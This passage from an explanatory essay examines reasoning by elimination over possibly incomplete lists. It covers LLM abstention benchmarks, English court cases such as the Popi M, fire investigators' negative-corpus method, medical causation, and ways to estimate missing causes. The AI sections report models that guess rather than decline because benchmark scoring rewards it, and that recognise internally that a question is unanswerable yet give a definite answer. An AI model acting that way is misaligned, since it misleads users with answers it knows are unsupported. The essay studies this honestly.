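Replacing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra's abstentions rose by 11 points, but would have risen by about 34 if it had abstained every time its preferred answer disappeared. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol's abstentions rose by 2 points out of a possible 58. Some of Sol's right answers must have been lucky guesses, but those can't explain a gap that large.

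Astra abstained on 74% of the altered questions (last column), but it also abstained on 63% of the unaltered ones. Most of its abstentions came from a general tendency not to answer these questions, and had little to do with whether the right answer was on the list. A test that used only altered questions would have missed this. A weakness of the study is that language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

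### Can models reason by elimination?

Early language models were poor at elimination even when the list was complete. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) gave seven models questions with two options and asked them to pick either the right option or the wrong one. The two tasks are logically equivalent, since ruling out one option leaves the other. Every model did worse when it had to pick the wrong option, and the smaller models often did worse than chance.

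When GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning, choosing the right answer and eliminating wrong ones led to the same answer on only 76% to 86% of questions, depending on the subject. Asking it twice for the right answer gave the same result at least 95% of the time. With longer lists, the accuracy of the LLaMA-2 models fell with each option they eliminated. Balepur and colleagues suggested that the training text contained many explanations of why an answer is right and few of why one is wrong. The gap between the two tasks was already smaller in larger models, and all seven models tested are now several generations old.

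Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) later measured how much elimination helps models that aren't asked to use it. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, they merged the options from several questions about the same passage into one long list. A model that recognizes the right answer should still find it there, but one that had chosen it as the least implausible of four may now prefer an option from another question. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the elimination credit, meaning the part of a model's score that depended on having only a few wrong options to reject.

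On one reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. When Eltahir and colleagues instead filled the list with answers to unrelated questions, no text model scored lower than on the ordinary multiple-choice test, so the length of the list didn't cause the drops. Weaker models therefore benefit a good deal from elimination, even though the earlier study found them bad at it. This is probably because a model can prefer the most plausible of four options without being able to explain what is wrong with the other three. Such a model couldn't tell when the most plausible option is also wrong.

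When the researchers removed two of every five right answers from the merged lists and let models reply "none", Gemini 3.8 Flash still gave an answer to 17% of the affected questions. Seven of the eight models with publicly available weights did so for 87% to 100%. All the models ran with reasoning switched off or at a low setting, so they might do better with more reasoning.

### Offering "none of the above"

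Listing "none of these" as an option helps. When Eltahir and colleagues put the same questions in ordinary multiple-choice form with that option on every list, the rates at which models wrongly chose an answer fell to between 10% and 56%. Ten of the eleven models also rejected more questions that did have a correct answer listed. Part of the change may come from the shorter lists.

Models still choose the catch-all less often than they should. Bedi and colleagues compared six models' scores on the 68 questions the clinician had approved, before and after replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers". DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. The other three fell by 26 to 37 percentage points, though the article's text and table are inconsistent about which model had which drop.

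Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned about medicine would have kept its score, because the medicine was the same. They take the lower scores as a sign that models match familiar patterns. But the altered question is also harder. A model can choose "reassurance" by recognizing it as the right response to a worried patient, but to choose "none of the other answers" it must confidently reject every other option. A competent doctor might lose some marks too, and the study did not compare the models with people.

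Models are less likely to choose "none of the above" when the wrong options are plausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), they chose it for 93% to 100% of lists that contained only random wrong options. When the wrong options came from the original question, the figure was 79% to 88% for a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 7% to 37% for a set based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. An engineer's list of causes resembles the legal questions more than the random lists, because engineers list only causes that could have brought down the website.

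Adding an escape option can also create new mistakes. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that models usually got right. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, and the models answered "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions had little effect.

### Why do models choose a wrong option?

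Models may choose a wrong answer from a list because they are following instructions. Someone who asks for the best option may want the least bad one, such as Venus when the options for the planet closest to the Sun are Venus, Earth and Mars. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) tested this with simple sums in *Wait, that's not an option*. For example, they asked what 0 + 0 is, offered 1 and 4, and told models to respond only with A or B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never objected, but when warned that the right answer might be missing, it objected or gave the right answer 99% of the time. It could do the sums, so it seems to have been following the instruction when it chose wrong answers earlier. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku even chose between random nouns, such as "chair" and "apple", as answers to a sum.

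Obedience explains less when a model is allowed to abstain, as every model in the medical test was. Kim and Jung found that Gemini 3.0 Flash made invalid choices 31% of the time when the prompt only stated the penalty, but 9% when the prompt explicitly said there might be no valid option. GPT-4.1-nano's rate fell from 76% to 46%, and no model's rate reached zero. Obedience also can't explain one result from the sums. Llama 3.1 405B resisted 91.5% of the time when told to pick an option regardless of whether it was correct, but only 42.5% of the time without that instruction.

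Another possibility is that models have learned to guess because guessing raises their scores. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, however unlikely it is to be right. On one set of factual questions, more than three quarters of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong, yet it scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini because GPT-5-mini often abstained. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may favour the one that guesses.

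A different scoring rule would change the best strategy. If abstaining earns a fraction t of a point, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. Giving nothing for abstaining and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer has the same effect, so a 75% threshold requires a penalty of three points. Kalai and colleagues propose printing the rule next to each question so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

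Multiple-choice benchmarks also reward models for assuming that the list of answers is complete. The right answer is nearly always on the list, so a model that makes this assumption scores better than one that questions it.

These arguments show that guessing is rewarded, but not that the reward caused models to guess. Better evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no proper answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often made up the missing information. In another family of models,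 abstention got worse during the training stage that rewards answers a program can check.

Training can also reduce wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training did so without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. *CLEAR* (2026), a test of 17 models on medical questions, found that most of them abstained more reliably when they worked through a question step by step. The harm may come from training that rewards only a finished, correct answer, rather than from reasoning itself.

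In Kim and Jung's experiment, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from half a point to two points hardly changed the models' choices, but this is weak evidence that models don't respond to incentives. A right answer earned four points throughout, so guessing was worthwhile at any confidence above 11% with the smallest penalty and above 33% with the largest. A model that was mistakenly 60% sure of an option should have chosen it every time. A much larger penalty would have been a better test.

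Finally, a model may not detect that the right answer is missing. That would fit the results on the legal questions, where models easily rejected random wrong options but were misled by plausible ones. In a test with questions about videos, *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that six models had almost as much confidence in their choice after the right answer was removed, and gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero.

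In other cases, models seem to notice that no listed answer is right and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem can be solved but often don't say so. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found models that expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A warning or a change in the training reward could help such models, whereas a model that finds the wrong answer convincing needs more knowledge or a better way of checking each option.

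### Guessing without a list

The company Artificial Analysis uses a set of 3,000 factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure a related behavior, how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate counts only the questions that the model fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's lower rate did not come with lower accuracy.

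According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the questions are open-ended, so they have no list of options that could be incomplete. A model does well by recognizing gaps in its knowledge. In a deletion test, a model that can correctly name Mercury as the planet closest to the Sun may still choose Venus when Mercury is removed from the options. Results on the Arctic questions show that a general tendency to decline isn't enough for that test. Astra declined far more often than Sol, but its abstention rate rose by only 11 percentage points when the right answer was removed.

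## When courts and fire investigators accept the last remaining cause

Unlike a language model, which can leave a question unanswered, a judge in a civil trial must decide which side wins. But the judge can still abstain on what happened, because the party bringing the claim carries the burden of proof. In an English civil case, that party must persuade the judge that its account is more likely to be true than not, and it loses if the evidence leaves the judge in doubt.

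A judge who has rejected every explanation but one can either accept the one that remains or find it unproved. The leading English case on that choice concerned a sunken ship.

### A submarine nobody saw

The *Popi M*, a cargo ship built in 1952, had badly worn hull plating by 1978. That summer it left Rouen for Yemen with bagged sugar, and on the morning of 5 August it was off Algeria in light winds and a calm sea. The crew heard a loud noise, and water poured into the engine room through a hole in the port side. The ship could have floated with only the engine room flooded, but the two rear holds also filled because an engineer did not fully close a watertight door and the crew had earlier removed some valves for maintenance. A British tanker rescued the crew, and the ship sank that evening in deep water.

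The ship's owners were insured against "perils of the sea" and had to prove that one of these had made the hole. They proposed a collision with a submerged submarine, while the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge, Mr Justice Bingham, chose between these two explanations. According to Lord Justice Toulson's account in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), a later case about a fire, each side admitted that its own theory was highly improbable and defended it only because the other side's seemed almost impossible.

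Bingham rejected the kind of wear and tear that the insurers' expert had described. The remaining explanations were a collision with a submarine and wear and tear by some unknown mechanism. He had seven good reasons for thinking a collision extremely improbable, and said he had been inclined to disbelieve it throughout. He still accepted the collision as the more probable of the two.

The Court of Appeal agreed with him. The insurers then appealed to the House of Lords, at that time the country's highest court, which reversed the decision in *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985). Lord Brandon, speaking for all five judges, thought that Bingham had followed Sherlock Holmes's maxim about eliminating the impossible. He gave three reasons why a trial judge should not:

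1. A judge does not always have to make a finding. If the evidence is poor enough, the only just course may be to hold that the party with the burden of proof has failed to discharge it.
2. The maxim applies only when all the relevant facts are known, so that the judge can properly eliminate every possible explanation except one.
3. A judge must apply the balance of probabilities with common sense. It makes no sense to find that an event was extremely improbable and also that it probably happened.

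The requirement to know all the relevant facts is the most important of these for arguments by elimination, and Bird includes a similar condition in his Holmesian inference. In the *Popi M* case the best evidence was the hole itself, which lay too deep for a diver to examine. A diver might have seen whether something had pushed the plates inwards or they had given way along a corroded seam. Without that evidence, Bingham could reject the insurers' proposed mechanism, but not every other way a worn hull might fail.

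Bingham did consider a catch-all for one family of causes, "wear and tear by an unknown mechanism". According to the extracts in *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)*, Lord Brandon thought Bingham's error was to regard himself as "compelled to choose between two theories", when he should have considered a third possibility, that the evidence left him in doubt. Unlike the two theories, this third option makes no claim about what happened to the ship.

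The appeal to common sense is less convincing. Lord Justice Sedley found it puzzling in a 2005 case about missing computers, which the High Court quotes in *Carl Nash v Volkswagen Financial Services (UK) Limited* (2023). "The law, like life, is littered with highly improbable events," he wrote, and judges should not disbelieve evidence of an event merely because such events are rare. For example, a lottery ticket is extremely unlikely to win, but we believe a winner who shows us the ticket and the result.

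"Improbable" can describe an event before or after we consider the evidence. If Bingham meant only that submarines seldom hit ships, he could consistently find that one probably hit this ship. But he contradicted himself if he still thought a collision extremely improbable after hearing all the evidence, as his remark about disbelieving the theory throughout suggests he did.

### What the survivor still has to prove

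Lord Brandon did not forbid elimination, and later judges have had to say when it is acceptable. The Court of Appeal did so in *Ide v ATB Sales Ltd and Another* (2008), which combined two cases. In one, a cyclist had fallen from a mountain bike, and the parties disputed whether the handlebar had broken before the fall and caused it, or had broken as a result. In the other, a Lexus had burned in a garage, and the trial judge had to decide whether the fire was caused by a fault in the car or in the garage's wiring. Both trial judges had found for the claimants after rejecting the alternative explanations, and the Court of Appeal upheld their decisions.

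Lord Justice Thomas explained that a judge may eliminate all the causes but one and then ask whether that one was probably the cause, but may not pick the least improbable of a series of improbable causes. He also said that a judge who ranks three causes may accept the most probable, provided they are the only three possible causes and the chosen one is "not improbable".

Both conditions matter. If a complete list contains three causes with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the first is the most probable but is still more likely to be false than true. The second condition must therefore require more than that the cause is plausible.

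### A rule of law or a conclusion of fact

*Nulty* shows how a judge can state the rule wrongly and still reach an acceptable result. In April 2005 a fire broke out at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes while Michael Nulty, a self-employed electrical engineer, was working there. The council that owned the centre sued him, and after his death his insurer contested the claim. Both sides agreed that there were only three possible causes: a cigarette end, an electrical spark from a disused cable that someone had left live, and arson by an intruder.

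The trial judge ruled out the intruder and called the cable a remote possibility. None of the three causes seemed likely to him on its own, but he held that the cigarette became "in law" the probable cause because the other two were very much less likely.

The Court of Appeal held that no such rule of law exists. Toulson wrote that after analysing the alternatives, a court must stand back and ask whether the suggested explanation is more likely than not to be true. Eliminating the alternatives may well lead the court to conclude that it is, but that is a question of fact that depends on the evidence and the gaps in it. In *Popi M*, there was more reason to remain agnostic than to believe in the submarine.

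A calculation shows why the trial judge's rule was too strong. Suppose a judge has excluded an intruder and thinks the cigarette was nine times as likely as the cable to have caused the fire. If there was no other possible cause, the probability that the cigarette started it is 90%. A 20% chance of some other cause lowers that to 72%. A 45% chance lowers it to just under half, and the council should then lose, even though the cigarette is still nine times as likely as the cable.

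Toulson would not have approved of the calculation. The council's barrister had argued that a judge could assign a probability to each item on a closed list and see whether one exceeded 50%. Toulson called this unsound because a past event either happened or did not, so nobody can properly say there is a 25% chance that it happened. This objection goes too far. A doctor who says that a patient probably has pneumonia is also talking about something already true or false, and "probably" describes the doctor's uncertainty. A better objection is that the percentages for the listed causes should add up to 100% only if the list is complete.

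The court nevertheless upheld the finding against Nulty, because the objections to the two remaining theories were of different kinds. For the cable to have caused the fire, all of the following had to happen:

- A rat gnawed through unusually tough insulation, although there was no evidence that rats do this.
- Someone moved the damaged section against bare metal during a power cut that day.
- A spark started a smouldering fire when the power came back.
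- The cable stayed live for more than half an hour, long enough for the growing fire to cause the other damage found on it.

The cigarette theory required nothing physically unusual. Nulty smoked, and he had been alone in the building. The main objection was that an experienced electrician and former part-time fireman would not be expected to smoke among waste paper, and he had always denied doing so. But he had reacted oddly when the police told him about a cigarette end found near where he had worked and then asked him for a DNA sample.

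This circumstantial evidence, which Toulson called compelling, was fairly thin. Much of the case against Nulty still came from the weakness of the alternatives and the agreement that there were only three. A defendant has a strong incentive to suggest other causes, so the parties to a lawsuit are less likely than an engineer working alone to miss an obvious one, though they can only suggest causes they know about.

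### Lists with and without support

In *Nash*, the trial judge declined to choose between two theories of what caused a car fire, and dismissed the owner's claim. The recently bought car had caught fire in a driveway 60 to 90 minutes after the owner parked it. The owner's expert blamed a defect in the car but could not identify one. The finance company's expert suggested that a passer-by had thrown away a cigarette and set fire to debris nearby. The owner objected that the cigarette would have had to travel about six metres.

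On appeal, the owner argued that the judge should first have chosen the better theory and then checked whether it was too improbable to accept. The High Court agreed that judges often proceed this way but held that they don't have to. This judge could go straight to whether the owner had proved a defect, and he was entitled to think that the real cause might be unknown. He did not need to speculate about causes that neither side had raised.

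Poor investigation can also defeat an argument by elimination. The judgment in *Nash* quotes *Graves v Brouwer*, a 2015 case in which the Court of Appeal overturned a finding about a house fire. There had been no adequate forensic investigation soon after the fire, and the trial judge had overlooked the gaps this left. The Court of Appeal said these gaps could leave the claimant unable to prove any cause.

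In other cases, the parties have good reason to trust a short list. Lord Neuberger (2012) considered such a case in *Grunwick Processing Lab Ltd v Perera*, where a photograph-processing company accused its industrial chemist of stealing silver he had sold to a jeweller. The company's records showed no loss, nobody had seen him take anything, and the trial judge could not say how he had done it. But the silver was in flakes, which only electrolysis produces, and the company's factory produced silver flakes that way.

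The Court of Appeal upheld the finding of theft. The chemical fact excluded a large class of sources without anyone having to list them, and the chemist had access to one of the few that remained. That fact did not prove that the silver came from this factory, since other businesses can use electrolysis too. The court had also rejected his changing accounts of where he got the silver. The missing entry in the company's records mattered little, because the records would not have revealed the loss and the silver amounted to only about 4% of production.

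### A cause "which cannot even be identified"

Judge Davies (2025), in *Christopher Stanley Smith v Turney William Logan & Anor*, applied these principles to a fire that had destroyed most of the evidence. The fire started in May 2018 around Mr and Mrs Logan's garden shed, in a village near Preston, and effectively destroyed their house and the one next door. More than ten years earlier, Mrs Logan's then partner had run an indoor extension cable from the kitchen to the sheds. The neighbour's insurer claimed that the fire started because rodents had damaged this cable.

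No rodent droppings, gnawed insulation or other direct evidence of this survived. The judge considered the alternatives:

| Possible cause | The judge's assessment |
|---|---|
| Arson | A remote possibility: no known motive, and an arsonist would have risked being seen from the houses in daylight |
| Lithium battery | A remote possibility: nobody could explain how an unused battery would have ignited |
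| A cigarette dropped by the neighbour's daughter | Possible, but it would have had to land or roll under the shed in wet weather, reach dry leaves, cause a brief fire that damaged the cable, die down, and flare up again later |
| Rodent damage to the cable | No serious obstacle, and consistent with the power failing about half an hour before Mr Logan saw flames |

Mr Logan had also repeatedly switched the power back on while looking for the fault, and each attempt could have produced more sparks. The judge compared the rodent theory with all the others, including "some other cause which cannot even be identified" because of the damage. He found that rodent damage had more likely than not caused the fire. He also found that the Logans should have had the cable checked, and he awarded the agreed £350,000.

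The judge did not claim that the list was complete, but he gave reasons for thinking an unlisted cause was unlikely. Witnesses had narrowed down where the fire began. Neither expert could suggest another cause, even one whose traces the fire would have destroyed. These reasons are weaker than the chemical fact in the silver case, but they were enough because the judge only had to find the rodent theory more likely than not, and he could explain how it fitted the timing of events.

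The judge also did not weigh the possibility that Mr Logan himself had dropped a cigarette, because that would still have made the Logans responsible and so could not help their defence. A court deciding who should pay does not always have to tell all the possible causes apart.

### Arson because nothing else turned up

The problem is more dangerous in fire investigation, because an investigator's conclusion may send someone to prison. Some investigators have used a method called negative corpus. They look for accidental ignition sources where the fire began, find none or rule out those they find, and conclude that someone set the fire deliberately, without any positive evidence of how. Investigators have also used the method to classify fires as accidental.

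Fires destroy evidence, so failing to find an accidental source is a poor test for arson. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 fires are accidental and 100 are arson, and that investigators fail to find the source in 20% of the accidental fires. If they never mistake arson for an accident, they will find no accidental source in 280 fires, of which 180 are accidental and 100, or about 36%, are arson.

In *The Death of Negative Corpus* (2012), Dennis Smith says that the method has a long history among fire investigators, and he criticises it for relying on an appeal to ignorance and on disjunctive syllogism. The appeal to ignorance is a fault, because an investigator who treats "we found no accidental source" as "there was no accidental source" makes a closed-world assumption. But disjunctive syllogism is valid. When it leads to a false finding of arson, the investigator has either wrongly excluded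 an accidental cause or failed to consider one.

The 2011 edition of NFPA 921, a guide to fire investigation from the American National Fire Protection Association, rejected negative corpus, the practice of naming a fire's cause by ruling out the others, without evidence for it. The 2021 edition, replaced in 2024, describes the method as inconsistent with the scientific method "because it generates untestable hypotheses". An investigator who has rejected every hypothesis, or who is left with two or more that cannot be rejected, must report the cause as "undetermined".

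The guide accepts elimination itself, which it calls "an integral part of the scientific method". Investigators should list the potential ignition sources in the area where the fire began and test each against reliable data. Facts must also support the remaining hypothesis. In some circumstances, the guide allows investigators to infer how a fire started without finding what ignited it, as long as they test the alternatives and their conclusion fits all the known facts.

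This exception matters because an arsonist can take the match or lighter away. If investigators always had to find it, they would have to call many deliberate fires undetermined. But the exception leaves room for dispute about which inferences have enough support. In *Negative Corpus vs Process of Elimination*, the fire investigators Scott Kuhlman and Chasity Owens discuss a commercial building where several small fires had started at about knee height while a single security guard was on duty. The debris contained no obvious ignition source. Kuhlman eliminated the plausible accidents, used experimental burns to work out a timeline, and concluded that the fires were deliberate.

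The defence tried to dismiss this as negative corpus, but the case ended in a conviction. Separate fires are positive evidence of arson, because an accidental explanation usually requires either several accidents or a way for one fire to have started the others. With only one point of origin, the same exclusions would have been much weaker evidence of arson.

### The fire on the porch

In *State of New Jersey v. Ronal Ordonez-Lima*, Judge Ostrer (2024) had to decide which side of this line a detective's reasoning fell on. Early on Christmas Day 2021, a fire in a Trenton row house killed two people. Prosecutors charged a man whose sister and brother-in-law had escaped from the house. They alleged that the brother-in-law had hit him during an argument the evening before. Surveillance video showed the defendant alone on the front porch, smoking a cigarette and then throwing it towards the street.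 Seconds after he apparently left, a small light flickered, and then flames rose from the base of the front door.

A detective reviewed the evidence that others had collected and concluded that the fire had started at the doorsill. He ruled out a discarded cigarette or match because the fire had grown too quickly. He ruled out mechanical and chemical causes because investigators had found no machinery or chemicals there, and he ruled out an electrical fault because the investigators at the scene had done so. The remaining explanation was that someone had held a flame to "available combustibles", which he did not identify.

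The court found two faults in this reasoning. Electrical wires ran up both sides of the door, and as far as the detective knew, no laboratory had examined them. Vytenis Babrauskas, a defence expert and a member of the committee that writes NFPA 921, testified that a visual inspection could not reliably rule out an electrical fault. The detective's conclusion therefore depended on ruling out an electrical fault, which nobody had properly done.

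The remaining explanation also lacked support. According to Babrauskas, a match cannot set fire to a wooden doorsill without other fuel, and there was no evidence of rubbish or anything similar on the porch. The detective admitted that his account of the fuel was partly speculation. One piece of debris tested positive for petrol, but he did not know where it had come from or whether it had anything to do with the fire.

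Prosecutors argued that the case fell within the guide's exception because there was petrol and cameras had recorded the fire near its start. Babrauskas replied that the exception was mainly for flash fires and explosions, which leave no traceable origin. The passages quoted in the judgment do not state that limit, so other investigators might read the exception more broadly. Even a broader reading would not have helped much, since the video was too poor to show what had burned first and nobody could connect the petrol to the fire.

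The court allowed the detective to testify about where the fire had started, but not that it was deliberate or that he had eliminated all accidental causes. The ruling did not decide whether the defendant was guilty, and the judge noted that other courts had allowed arson prosecutions to rest on circumstantial evidence alone. Jurors might therefore hear about the argument, the video and the doorsill and carry out the elimination themselves. With firearm exclusions and closed suspect pools, too, others can still draw the conclusion that an expert is barred from giving.

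Not all American courts require investigators to follow NFPA 921. Ostrer cites a federal appeals court that refused to call it the only reliable method, and a Colorado court that reached the same view in 2023. In 2006, before the guide adopted its current position, a New Jersey court accepted an opinion based on elimination. The court in Ostrer did not have to decide whether investigators must follow the guide, because the detective had testified that they must, and courts generally hold experts to a method they claim to have used.

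OSAC's *Strengthening Fire and Explosion Investigation in the United States* (2021), by a committee of forensic specialists, reports that the guide has changed civil litigation much faster than criminal cases.

### Diseases with no known cause

American courts also hear arguments by elimination from people who say that a drug or chemical made them ill. These claimants normally have to prove both that the substance can cause the disease and that it caused theirs. For the second point, medical experts often use differential etiology, in which they "rule in" every plausible cause of the claimant's disease and then "rule out" causes until the substance is the most likely one left. Courts sometimes call this differential diagnosis, although a diagnosis identifies the disease rather than its cause.

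The method can work well when the patient's history includes a test of the suspected cause. In *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi* (1999), a federal appeals court accepted a doctor's opinion that talc at work had caused a man's severe sinus trouble. His symptoms had improved when he stayed away from work and returned when he went back. The outcome changed with the suspected cause, as it did in Semmelweis's hand-washing trial.

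It works poorly when most cases of a disease have no known cause, which doctors call idiopathic. Suppose a group of workers would normally have 100 cases of a disease, and exposure to a solvent adds 50. If we know nothing else about a worker who has the disease, the chance that the solvent caused it is 50 out of 150, or 33%. How much elimination helps depends on how many of the 100 normal cases have causes that a doctor can check:

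| Normal cases with no known cause | Cases left after ruling out every known alternative | Chance that the solvent was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 50 from the solvent, 20 unexplained | 71% |
| 80 of 100 | 50 from the solvent, 80 unexplained | 38% |

Only in the first row does elimination make the solvent more likely than not. But a high share of unexplained cases is not always fatal to a claim. If the solvent had added 150 cases instead of 50, it would be the probable cause even before the doctor ruled anything out, at 60%, and ruling out the known alternatives would raise this to 65% in the second row. An expert therefore needs to know how much the exposure raises the risk as well as which other causes are absent. (The calculation assumes that the solvent only adds cases and that the worker is typical of the group.)

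In *Milward v. Rust-Oleum* (2016), a refrigeration technician blamed benzene for his leukaemia, a rare type with no known cause in some 70% to 80% of cases. His expert ruled out the known alternatives, then ruled out an unknown cause simply because benzene was a possible cause. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of the expert's opinion. Her reasoning was circular, since finding a possible cause does not show that an unknown cause was absent.

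Another federal appeals court took a more permissive view in *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017). A young man had died of a very rare lymphoma after taking drugs that suppress the immune system, and his parents blamed the drugs. Most cases of this lymphoma also have no known cause. The trial judge excluded the parents' experts, but the appeals court reversed. It held that experts need not rule out every other possible cause and may draw on their clinical experience.

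The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because both courts were deciding whether a jury should hear the evidence, not whether the substance had caused the disease. Large studies are also hard to carry out for a disease as rare as the lymphoma. Still, doctors can't learn from clinical experience how often an unknown cause is responsible unless they can recognise such cases.

The 2011 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, advised that differential etiology is valid only if the substance can cause the disease and a substantial proportion of the competing causes are known. It said the method is of little use for some conditions, such as most birth defects. A fourth edition appeared in 2025.

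### Who loses when the cause is unknown

These rules treat a cause that nobody has listed in different ways:

| Rule | Treatment of an unlisted cause | Result if serious doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes's maxim | Assumes there is none | The last listed cause wins |
| English civil law | Leaves room for it when judging whether the claimant's theory is more likely than not | The claimant loses |
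| NFPA 921 | Requires positive support for the surviving theory | The investigator reports "undetermined" |
| Differential etiology after *Milward* | Requires a reason to think that an unknown cause was not responsible | The judge may exclude the expert's opinion |
| Differential etiology after *Wendell* | Lets an expert discount it on the basis of clinical experience | The jury may hear the opinion and decide |

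The same fire could therefore have different official explanations. In the garden shed case, the experts agreed that either an electrical fault or a smouldering cigarette could explain a fire that began under the shed. An investigator following NFPA 921 who could not reject either would have had to report the cause as undetermined. The judge could find that a rodent had probably damaged the cable, because an English civil court requires only that the claimant's theory be more than 50% likely.

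An "undetermined" report does not make anyone pay, and another investigator can reopen the question. But when a judge is left in doubt, the party with the burden of proof immediately loses. The owners of the *Popi M* could not recover their loss, although the court never found that the insurers were right about what caused the hole.

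## How a system can state that its list may be incomplete

A fire investigator who writes "undetermined" warns readers that the question is open, but they can't tell from that word alone what to check next. An AI system that has worked through a list of causes could be more specific. For example, it could report which of its records are complete, or how likely it would be to come up with another cause if it kept going. Researchers have developed methods for this, though mostly for other problems.

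### Declaring which records are complete

The engineer's update log can rule out a faulty update only if it records every release. A database can store information about its completeness alongside the data. In 1989 Amihai Motro proposed declaring which parts of a database are complete, and in 1996 Alon Levy studied how to tell from such declarations whether the answer to a particular query is complete. The local closed-world assumption depends on declarations like these.

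*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines completeness by comparing a source with an imaginary ideal source that contains every true fact on the subject. A source is complete for a question if it would give the same answer as the ideal source. Recall is the share of the ideal answer that the real source contains. The paper's example database records that Marie Curie was a citizen of Poland but omits Russia and France, so its recall for her citizenships is one third.

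Nobody has the ideal source, so we have to judge completeness another way. If a text gives the total, such as 218 winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, we can compare it with the number of entries in the database. Razniewski and colleagues also describe estimating completeness from the overlap between separate samples.

The overlap method can be tried on a list of causes. Say two engineers each write down possible reasons for the outage without talking to each other. The first thinks of 12, the second thinks of 10, and six appear on both lists. The first engineer found six of the second engineer's ten causes, which suggests that the first list covers about 60% of the possibilities. The total should then be about 12 / 0.6 = 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are missing from both.

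This calculation assumes that the engineers found their causes independently and that every cause was equally easy to think of. Two people with the same training will both remember the obvious causes and forget the obscure ones. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

A more basic problem is that a complete list of causes is hard to define. Razniewski and colleagues point out that an ideal source makes sense only for well-defined questions. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it isn't clear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should also count as hobbies, so nobody could say when a list of his hobbies was complete. The possible causes of an outage, like hobbies and unlike citizenships, have no clear boundary. Completeness declarations are therefore most useful for the other half of an elimination, which is deciding whether a particular record is complete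 enough to rule a candidate out.

These declarations also need to be kept up to date. If a team starts releasing updates through a second system, the declaration that the old log is complete becomes false. A false declaration is worse than none, because it leads the system to answer "no" with confidence when the update may just be missing from the log. Even a correct declaration helps only if the system uses it, and several models in ClosureBench asked for more information when a complete record was already enough to settle the question.

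### Constructing a counterexample

Programmers often ask a language model whether part of a program has a bug, and the right answer may depend on code the model hasn't seen. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, gives the example of a short function that saves the location of some data, erases a record, and then reads the first item of the data. Whether the function always returns zero depends on how the record stores the data. If the data is inside the record, erasing the record also erases the data, and the function always returns zero. If the record contains only the address of data stored elsewhere, the data survives and the function may return something else.

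Liu and colleagues call any way of filling in the missing code a completion. A claim that something *can* happen is correct if it happens in at least one admissible completion, while a claim that something *always* happens must hold in all of them. To find out what a bug report assumes, they have a language model write the missing code so that the program runs and the bug appears. They call the result a witness.

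An AI-generated report to the developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, illustrates the problem. The report warned that the program could copy a text into a space too small for it. But the program checks the text's length first, so the text could overflow only if a function outside the code fragment returned 40 characters with no end marker while giving the length as 20. The real function doesn't behave like that, so the report was a false alarm.

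"It must be the network" is an *always* claim. It implies that the network failed in every situation that fits the engineer's checks, so one plausible counterexample defeats it. The engineer could ask a model to describe a situation in which the database responds, no update has gone out, the network is working and the site is still down. An expired certificate would be a good answer. This request is more specific than "what else could it be?", and it doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of "something else".

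If the model can't think of a counterexample, that is weak evidence that none exists, especially if the same model wrote the original list. The engineer also has to decide which counterexamples to take seriously, because no elimination will succeed if every conceivable story counts. Liu and colleagues have the same problem with code. If any completion is allowed, almost every reported bug is "possible", but the usual conventions don't fully settle which completions to allow, because even some standard functions are exceptions to them. They report that witnesses, which show what assumptions would make a conclusion true, helped to separate bug reports with plausible assumptions from those with unrealistic ones. However, the model may have relied on different assumptions to reach that conclusion.

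### Estimating what a model has not said yet

Suppose the engineer starts 20 separate conversations with a model and asks each time for one possible cause of the outage. The network comes up eight times, the database five times, and an update and a surge in traffic twice each. A full disk, a wrong address record and a deliberate attack come up once each. How likely is the next reply to give a cause that hasn't come up yet?

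The Good–Turing estimate is the share of the replies that occurred exactly once. Here it is 3/20, or 15%. The reasoning behind it is short:

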